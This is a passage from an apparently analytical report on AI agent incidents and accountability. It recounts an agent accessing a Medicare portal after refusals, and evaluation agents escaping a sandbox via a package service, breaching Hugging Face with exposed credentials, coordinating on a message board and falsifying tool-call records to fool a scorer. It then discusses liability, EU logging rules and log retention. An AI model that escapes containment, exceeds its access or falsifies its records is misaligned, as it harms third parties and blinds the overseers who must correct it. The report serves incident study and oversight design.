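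OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 28 September the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once the investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

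The concession fits the later timeline. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability in five days, including a weekend and a day and a half before anyone read the e-mail, without asking OpenAI any questions. A few sentences in mid-August naming the portal and the date would apparently have been enough for the agency to start repairs, even if OpenAI could not yet explain why the AI agent had acted as it did. OpenAI instead delayed the warning so that it could fully reconstruct the incident first.

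### Was it a hack?

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes two Australian ministers describing a break-in. Albanese said the agent met blocks that told it "no" and found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. The article also includes OpenAI's milder first account, which said its review had identified "activity" involving several government websites, in which its models "took actions we did not intend".

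The two sides have since moved closer. OpenAI now says that its models accessed the websites in unauthorised ways. Marles called the impact relatively minor and said that the Medicare system itself had not been compromised. The remaining dispute is whether an agent that used a public interface, with no password and no malicious aim, committed a hack in the ordinary or the criminal sense. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law.

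That dispute is partly about the meaning of a word and partly about facts that a log could settle. The exact requests would show whether the server had explicitly denied access or merely returned an error, which a program might reasonably treat as a reason to try again. The agent's reasoning text might show whether it had recognised a boundary before crossing it. The test file also matters, since looking up statistics does not require writing to somebody else's server. OpenAI offered the agency supporting evidence, but the activity logs remain unpublished, so outsiders have to choose between conflicting descriptions of what happened.

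The descriptions have already changed once. In September Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other government websites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. According to the timeline drawn from the tabled documents, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Institute and failed. Both statements can be literally true, because the agent got no non-public data. But someone who relied on the September version would have missed the sign that the agent was looking for restricted data before it reached Medicare.

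### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The victim of the second incident, Hugging Face, did notice it. Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access and could obtain software packages only through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

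According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents used that service first to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. They found login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed there, and used them to enter Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, aiming to do well on the test.

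The report also lists what OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had picked up earlier:

- On 12 May an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and they grew into a message board.
- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that it was using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
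- On 5 July, after the package service had failed under the load, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the login that many agents had shared.
- On 7 July the cyber evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as OpenAI missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI missed the first note, which went unread, but the activity of 26 May, the alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July all reached employees. OpenAI says that at the time of the July repairs, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. One group of responders had identified the board a week before those repairs. The records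 existed and some people understood parts of them, but nobody had combined the information.

### How two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. Hugging Face therefore had a rough idea of the kind of attacker but could not identify it from the evidence it had.

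On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. During that time, agents took control of more parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

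The link appeared on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack on its systems. Hugging Face also had the same outside account in its records, along with the internet address of OpenAI's package service. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) singles out this exchange as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

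The three matches were a reused credential, a shared storage account and an address. All were by-products of the attack, and none was an identifier issued to an agent. The credentials would have pointed investigators towards the people who had lost them. A proof-of-possession scheme or a shared trace identifier works only if the agent uses it, and an agent that enters a system with someone else's login does not bring an identifier of its own. Attribution in this case relied on two organisations each keeping ordinary security records and then comparing them, which happened almost by accident.

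It also identified only the company. To find out which agents had done what, investigators needed the agents' own transcripts.

### What the agents' messages revealed

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study those transcripts, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

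The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and reasoning text. They matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that had written and read them. This let them follow an idea from the agent that proposed it to the agents that carried it out, which they could not have done with either source alone.

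About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Among 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The matching also revealed some organisation among the agents. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point worked on a task that originated with that agent.

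In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' experiment, the task was to identify one responsible agent and one decisive step. That task does not fit an attack by hundreds of agents. One agent found the exposed credentials and devised the first way in. Another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and became an important coordinator of the attack. Correcting either of them might have made no difference, because the others had the same goal and could read the same messages. An investigator can establish which agent did each of these things, and when, but still be unable to identify a single agent as responsible for the attack.

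The reasoning text was most useful for understanding the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to find the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, which was the prevailing explanation Fortune (2026) reported in July. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce the right answer by a forbidden route, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

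The correction matters because a company that believed the first explanation would protect its answer keys, whereas the second suggests examining the impossible tasks and what agents come to believe about how their work will be graded. Network logs could not have shown which explanation was right, because they would record the same intrusion in either case.

### Records that the agents falsified

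The agents tried to alter their transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering them. Some found a way to break out of their containers, the closed environments they ran in, and replace part of the software that executed their tool calls. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another.

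Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The falsified calls they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but returned another. More careful falsification would have been harder to detect, and they knew of cases their search had missed, so the true share is probably higher.

This is a documented case of what had been a theoretical objection to hash-chained logs, because the entries were already false when the software wrote them. It also supports the argument of Sardianos and colleagues that recording software should run where agents cannot reach it, although these agents reached much that OpenAI had thought they could not.

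The agents made little effort to change their reasoning text, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. Several wrote out, in plain words, their plans to deceive the scorer. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that the models may not have learned to treat this text as something a scorer looks at, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. If so, the text was valuable as evidence partly because nobody had used it for grading.

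The record had other gaps. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI could supply exact times. Many transcripts also lacked some activity because a container had been reset. To measure how much was missing, the researchers randomly selected 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This kind of check is useful for any investigation because it estimates how complete the records are.

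They could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They also could not rule out that agents had edited the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained enough control to do so by 19 July.

### Models as investigators

Nobody could have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided the computing free. It was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

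This was, in effect, a much larger and more realistic version of the 2025 experiment, with a far stronger model and no answer key. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors were subtler. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading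 about. Some of the attackers ran on the same model, so the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific case of this.

They believe a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, so they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident. The broad findings, such as the existence of the board and the number of agents on it, rest on countable data. Accounts of what a particular agent meant deserve more caution, because often a model selected and summarised them and no person read the full transcript.

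The investigation's terms also limited it. The researchers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions covering the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out this restriction. The warnings in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's own response were out of scope. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone, in a report that the researchers did not see before publication and did not check. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' published text, although they say that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to their conclusions.

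### How long each step took

The intervals in the table start from the agents' first known access to the affected systems. The Medicare dates are all in Australian time. Bot Mutiny gives 84 days between access and notice, but that figure combines an access date in UTC with a notice date in Australian time.

| Interval | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Access until the affected organisation noticed | It did not notice before OpenAI's notice | About 2 days |
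| Access until OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | At most 54 days | 9 days |
| OpenAI's knowledge until its notice | At least 29 days | Same day |
| Access until notice | 83 days | 9 days |
| Notice until someone at the affected organisation read it | 35.5 hours | Direct contact |
| Notice until the public knew whose agents were responsible | 14 days | 1 day |

The more serious intrusion has the shorter intervals in every row that allows a comparison. One reason may be that the victim, Hugging Face, had noticed the attack and was already investigating. It had its own evidence to compare with OpenAI's, and it had disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so OpenAI had little room to finish a private inquiry first. Services Australia had no evidence of its own, so everything it could learn, and when it could start learning it, depended on the organisation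 whose agent had caused the problem.

How quickly notice was given did not depend on how well anyone understood the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI had only a few matching records linking its agents to the attack, and it was still revising its understanding when the outside researchers arrived nine days later. In the Medicare case, it had documented a finding at least four weeks before it wrote to the agency.

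The nine-day figure for Hugging Face is also too low if the count starts with the first message on the board, on 12 May. OpenAI realised what its agents had done 69 days after that.

### Two shorter incidents

During cyber testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents behaved in unsanctioned ways. The Institute contained the incident within an hour. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders also traced an alert to a particular evaluation, but they let the run continue. Wijk and colleagues cite the Institute's report when they mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

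The Information reported that in March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted bad advice in reply, without the engineer's approval. The colleague, not the agent, then carried out the harmful action by following that advice, and for about two hours company and user data was open to employees who had no permission to see it.

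A log of actions in that case would correctly show that the colleague changed the access settings, but not why. To find the agent's part, an investigator would need the forum post, a marker showing that an agent wrote it, and some record that the colleague had relied on it. The post and the marker are easy to keep, but the colleague's memory might be the only evidence of that reliance.

### What might have changed the outcome

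Nobody has rerun these incidents with different controls, so what follows is inference from the published accounts.

For the Medicare portal, limits set beforehand on either the agent or the portal look most promising. A research agent that could only fetch ordinary web pages could not have sent instructions to the server. The portal was also a dated system, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. A runtime check might also have worked if it had paused the agent after repeated refusals. Verifiable identity would have helped less. Services Australia could have used a signed request to find out whom to call, but only after noticing that something was wrong. Better records at the agency might have shortened the 83 days by letting it find the access itself. More detailed records at OpenAI would not have shortened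 the last 29 of those days, because the company already had the facts by then.

At OpenAI in July, several controls failed together. Stronger limits would probably have helped most, since the agents depended on one shared service that could reach the outside world on their behalf. OpenAI has removed that service from the environment and now separates high-risk runs behind two layers of network isolation. Removing the shared login on 5 July was sensible but came too late to stop agents that had learned other routes. Giving each agent its own credentials from the start would have made it much easier to see which agent had written to the board, and might have led someone to take it seriously in May or June. Those credentials would have been less useful once agents were creating administrator accounts for themselves.

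OpenAI emphasizes runtime monitoring. It says the system it now uses to check agents' reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but it is the company's own estimate about a known incident, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate. The alert would also have helped only if the team had acted on it. On 27 June, the team had an alert, an accurate explanation of its source and two weeks to respond. The more relevant change may be that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

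The British incident suggests what such a rule can achieve. An hour is too short to review logs after the fact, so someone or something with the power to stop the test was probably watching it.

At Meta, the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Requiring that approval would have been the obvious safeguard, but it would have prevented the harm only if the engineer had recognised the advice as bad. A limit on the access settings might have been more dependable. If exposing user data to a wider group of employees had required a second person's consent, the colleague could not have exposed it alone, even by following the agent's advice exactly.

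## Who should answer for an agent, and how much should be logged?

Suppose the purchasing firm establishes that copy 17 took the false account number from message 9, and that copy 3 of the payment sub-agent sent 4,800 euros to that account on behalf of clerk 204. The firm has now fully traced the payment, but the only person in the delegation chain is the clerk, who asked the agent to settle the week's invoices. She never saw the new account number and did not write the rule that let the payment through. If the firm held her responsible because the chain starts with her, it would blame someone who had little chance to prevent the loss.

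Sometimes the responsible person does not appear in the chain. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate request that leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A trace would point to the booking agent, but the person best placed to prevent the mistake was whoever designed the handoff between the two agents. The request should have been a form with required fields, which would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

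In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) claim that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They treat each delegation between agents as a potential gap in accountability, because organisations rarely assign responsibility for it explicitly.

### What each party controlled

It is fairer to ask what each party could have done differently with the information it had at the time. The table lists the answers for the 4,800-euro payment, assuming that a forged e-mail caused it.

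| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, its updates, and what customers learned about its weaknesses | Which e-mails the agent read, and what it was free to pay |
| Deploying firm | The agent's permissions, the payment rule, access to the supplier register, and the records | How the model weighed message 9 against the contract |
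| Clerk 204 | Her instruction, and the decision to use the agent | The agent's steps and the payment rule |
| Named owner of the agent | Whatever powers the firm gave her, such as stopping the agent or refusing it new permissions | Individual payments, unless the agent had to ask her |
| Tool provider (here, the bank) | Which requests its payment interface accepted, and what it checked and logged | Why the agent chose that account |

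On these facts, the firm bears most of the responsibility. It let an agent that reads outside e-mail pay any account, and its only rule checked the payment amount. The developer could not have made the model immune to hidden instructions, but it would share the blame if it had concealed a known weakness or changed the model without notice. The bank carried out a valid request, so its share depends on what checks it had promised.

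If the clerk had given the agent a friend's account number, she would answer for the misuse, but the firm would still have to explain why nothing checked that number against the register. If someone had approved the payment, the approver's responsibility would depend on what the approval request showed.

When a firm buys an agent instead of building one, as many do, Reid and colleagues treat the firm and its vendor as jointly deploying a single agent. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, because each controls part of the system, but an insurer can't work out from it how to divide a loss. The firm and the vendor need to agree by contract beforehand how to divide losses and who keeps which logs.

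Analysing the causes of an incident will not show how to divide the loss either. Ezell and colleagues accept that the same fault can belong to more than one category. For example, an agent may pursue the wrong goal because its developer rewarded the wrong behaviour in training or because the user described the task badly. They advise investigators to choose the category that best helps them find a correction. The overlap helps with prevention because the firm can fix both faults. A court dividing the loss needs a different kind of finding, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether incident reports should be used to document incidents, reproduce them or decide liability.

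### A named owner

An agent's permissions and memory remain after its instances end and employees change jobs. Supporters of named ownership want one person to approve what the agent may do, receive its alerts, stop it when necessary and explain its actions to outsiders. Without such a person, each team may assume that another is dealing with a warning. Several groups at OpenAI had some of the relevant information before the Hugging Face attack, and an owner with the authority to stop the runs might have combined it.

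The objection is that an owner without real control becomes a scapegoat. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that agents act faster and on a larger scale than human reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and their owner spends eight hours a day reading them, at three minutes each. She would read 160, or 1.6%. If one of the other 9,840 included a bad payment, her name in the register would give the company someone to blame but would not have made the payment less likely.

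One person may also be responsible for too many agents to keep track of. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite ratios of more than 80 machine identities to each human one, counting service accounts and access tokens as well as agents. At 80 to one, a firm with 500 employees would have 40,000 machine identities. If fifty managers shared them equally, each would answer for 800, and few could say what all of theirs did.

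The objection is a better reason to give owners more power than to have no owners. An owner needs access to the records, time to use them, authority to pause the agent without anyone's permission, and a veto over new permissions. After the 4,800-euro payment, the firm should ask what the owner could have known and done before 09:02. If she had requested a check on account numbers and the finance director had refused, the director should answer for the missing check. Even an owner with all these powers should normally have to explain what happened but not repay the money. The firm chose to use the agent and benefits from it, so it should bear the loss unless the owner acted dishonestly or with gross carelessness.

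Fear of blame can also keep incidents hidden. An owner who expects to lose her job over a wrong payment has a reason to record it as a typing error. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's rules on reporting aviation incidents as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with treating the people who report fairly. Those rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identities, and include a "just culture" that protects people from punishment for honest mistakes.

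### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main logging duties to "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A firm that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
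| Article 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 73 | The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the timetable but not the wording of these four provisions. The December 2027 date applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Guides written before July 2026, including Kurtz and Krawiecka's, still give 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties.

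A system already in use when the duties start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An agent that screens job applicants would have to comply, but one that pays supplier invoices probably falls outside Annex III, so these articles may never require the purchasing firm to log what its agent does.

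Article 73 is in force, but providers probably don't have to report anything under it before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the same later dates as the logging duties.

### Two gaps in the rules

Pustozerova and colleagues note that the logging articles do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A provider could therefore plausibly argue that a log of payments and errors was enough, but the purchasing firm's log would then omit the 08:57 entry, when the agent saved the false account number in its memory. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the logging articles, and technical standards will add detail, so the gap could close without another change in the law.

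Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps. If a forged e-mail altered the agent's memory in January and the agent first used the false number in August, a firm that kept logs for only six months would have a record of the payment but not of the e-mail.

They also observe that a compromise triggers the reporting duty only if it causes harm. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If a clerk found the thief's account number in the agent's memory before any money moved, the provider would not have to report it, even if the same weakness exposed hundreds of other customers. The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot would likewise fall outside the duty unless someone used it to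 cause such harm.

A duty to report every compromise could produce more reports than regulators can examine, because agents that read outside e-mail may receive hidden instructions every day. A narrower rule might cover only cases in which an outsider's text got past the safeguards and changed an agent's memory, its permissions or a consequential action. This would still capture near misses, which Pustozerova and colleagues consider a valuable source of lessons.

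### Who reports, and who must help

When one company develops both an agent's general-purpose model and the system built on it, it reports serious incidents mostly to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, which passes the information to the national authority. The Office can inspect the company's premises, copy its records and order it to keep data. It can also fine the company up to five years after an infringement. But the company may delete ordinary logs after six months, so an order to keep them helps only if it arrives before they are deleted.

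The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk agent to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Tools made public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A provider that builds its payment connection from such a tool may have nobody to ask for missing records.

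A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then explain the system's known limitations and failure modes and give the new provider targeted technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should make such a change. A vendor can therefore shift much of the burden to its customer with a sentence in the documentation, so a buyer should check for that sentence before adapting an agent to a new purpose.

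### Rules outside the EU

Binding rules written for agents' logs are harder to find elsewhere. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the EU, the United States and China as developing incompatible frameworks. They identify NIST's risk management framework as the usual standard in practice in the US, but it is non-binding guidance. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains provisions on AI and applies more broadly outside China than before. Kurtz and Krawiecka judge AI regulation in general to be weakest on agents' tools, on limiting data access to the task, and on attributing actions when several agents are involved. This broad judgement does not rule out a binding requirement in a particular country or industry.

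Older rules that don't mention agents may also apply to them. Chan and colleagues report that the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A firm that trades through an agent would be unwise to assume it is exempt from such a rule. When an agent works across borders, the firm may also have to work out which country's rules apply to each part of the run, a problem that Pustozerova and colleagues regard as legally and technically open.

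### The case against logging everything

An agent's log can contain far more than the agent's own actions. If the purchasing agent can search a shared drive, its log may include salaries or medical certificates that it opened by mistake. Chan and colleagues note that such logs may be personal data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The GDPR requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need for their stated purpose, but investigators often can't tell what they need until after an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues say that researchers have yet to examine this conflict in depth.

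Logs can also be used to watch staff. A record of how long a clerk takes to answer approval requests is useful to an investigator, but if the firm collects it all year, her manager can also use it to see how fast she works. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of their activity passes through the companies that run them. A firm could reduce the risk by barring the use of agent logs in performance reviews, though employees would have to trust it to follow that rule.

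Detailed logging can also conflict with protecting trade secrets. A full log of the purchasing agent would reveal suppliers' prices, contract terms and the firm's instructions to the model. Business customers have therefore asked model providers for contracts that bar them from storing inputs or outputs. Some providers offered such terms on condition that they could still check for abuse in real time, which protects the customer's secrets but leaves no record for a later investigation.

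Collecting all this data in one place creates a target. A thief who broke into the log store would get the contents of many mailboxes and contracts without having to fool any agents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a subtler attack that exploits reporting itself: someone causes an incident at a competitor so that the law will force it to disclose confidential details. Attackers who know the reporting scheme may also design attacks that it will not capture.

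### What storage costs

Storage is often a weaker objection than it first appears. The basic calculation is:

storage = runs per day × size of each run × days kept

A company that logs 2 MB for each of 10,000 agent runs a day adds 20 GB of logs daily. Keeping 183 days of logs takes 3,660 GB, which would cost about 73 euros a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte.

The recording method affects storage much more than these figures suggest. An agent's software resends the whole prompt to the model at every step. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 10 KB, the final prompt is 2 MB, but saving the complete prompt at every step would take 10 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 201 MB. The company can avoid this by saving each item once and recording which items each prompt contained.

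The table compares several policies. Its last two rows assume that 5% of the runs, or 500 a day, include a payment.

| What the company keeps | Total held |
|---|---|
| Each item once, for six months | 3.7 TB |
| Each item once, for two years | 14.6 TB |
| The complete prompt at every step, for six months | 368 TB |
| Payment runs for two years, other runs for 30 days | 1.3 TB |
| Payment runs for two years, other runs for six months | 4.2 TB |

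Reading the logs is likely to cost more than keeping them. Six months of activity comes to 1.83 million runs. If a model could examine each run for one euro, searching them all would cost 1.83 million euros, so the records need an index by account, supplier, tool and memory entry. Protecting the data, answering requests from people named in it and deleting it on time add costs that do not depend on the price of storage.

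### Redaction and limited access

Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting the logs that go into an incident report, and the method of redaction greatly affects what an investigator can learn from them. If the purchasing firm deleted every account number, she could no longer see that the number in message 9 matched the one in the payment. She could still see the match if the firm replaced each account number with its own code and used that code throughout. She would still need the original text to look for a hidden instruction, so permanently deleting an e-mail's contents could remove the evidence of an attack.

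Limiting who can see the log avoids that loss. Chan and colleagues separate how much detail a person sees from how many records she can open. At the purchasing firm, managers might see only weekly totals, auditors might see runs without names, and an investigator might open run 5521 in full after showing an independent person why she needs it.

This slows the investigator and can prevent her from finding evidence she did not know to ask for. If the false account number entered the agent's memory during an earlier run, she would need permission to read more than run 5521. The firm could let her search all runs for the account ending 0417 and open only those that matched, but she would miss a run in which the attacker had written the number in words unless someone approved a broader search.

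### Keeping risky runs longer

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer where incidents would be more likely or more severe, such as with agents that make purchases or help people with financial decisions. In the storage table, keeping payment runs for two years and the rest for 30 days takes about a third of the space of keeping everything for six months. For a high-risk system, however, 30 days would be below the legal minimum.

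How much evidence an investigator loses depends on whether the firm classified the risk of each run correctly. A run that reads a supplier's e-mail looks low-risk, but an attacker may use the e-mail to plant text in the agent's memory that influences a later payment. The firm should therefore treat any run that changes lasting memory as risky, even if it spends no money. It should also suspend log deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

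The firm can't rely on the model developer to keep a copy. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a fuller investigation impossible, but suggest that strict conditions for them could at least reduce some incidents, such as deliberate misuse.

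### Who holds the log

A firm that might have to pay for an incident may have a reason to change or delete its records. Tamper-evident methods can expose a changed entry, but they cannot restore a deleted log. An independent custodian could hold a copy and refuse to delete it early. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

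The custodian is one more organisation that thieves can attack and that must approve each request. If it holds only encrypted data and the firm holds the key, the firm cannot secretly destroy the log but can still obstruct an investigation by withholding the key. Giving the custodian the key solves that problem but exposes suppliers' contracts to another company. For routine invoices, a separate department with no control over the agents may be independent enough. An outside custodian is easier to justify when an incident could lead to a large claim against the firm.

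### Separating what is logged from what is disclosed

A firm can keep a detailed log without publishing a detailed report, but much of the dispute over privacy treats the two as the same thing. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a firm needs to reconstruct an incident from the information it releases. They suggest different levels of detail for the public, people trying to reproduce an incident, and courts. Standard reports would use categories instead of free text, and each category would contain enough cases to avoid identifying a firm.

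This protection leaves outside researchers with less detail. A public entry might read "compromise through e-mail, unauthorised payment, no human approval". Researchers could use it to count such cases, but not to test whether the model had followed a hidden instruction or acted on a false statement about a bank account. An official investigator with access to the complete log would lose much less detail.

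Published totals can also reveal confidential information. Suppose a regulator publishes a category only when it contains at least ten reports, and a competitor files nine false ones about payment agents. If the category then appears, the competitor knows that at least one other firm has reported an incident. The regulator can make this harder by verifying who submits reports, which slows reporting, and by adding small random changes to the totals, which makes them less exact.

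For the 4,800-euro payment, the firm could publish only the category, give the bank the entries about the transfer, and show its auditor all of run 5521. The real supplier would need to know that someone had impersonated it, and when, so it could warn its other customers. It would not need the clerk's approval times or other suppliers' prices.
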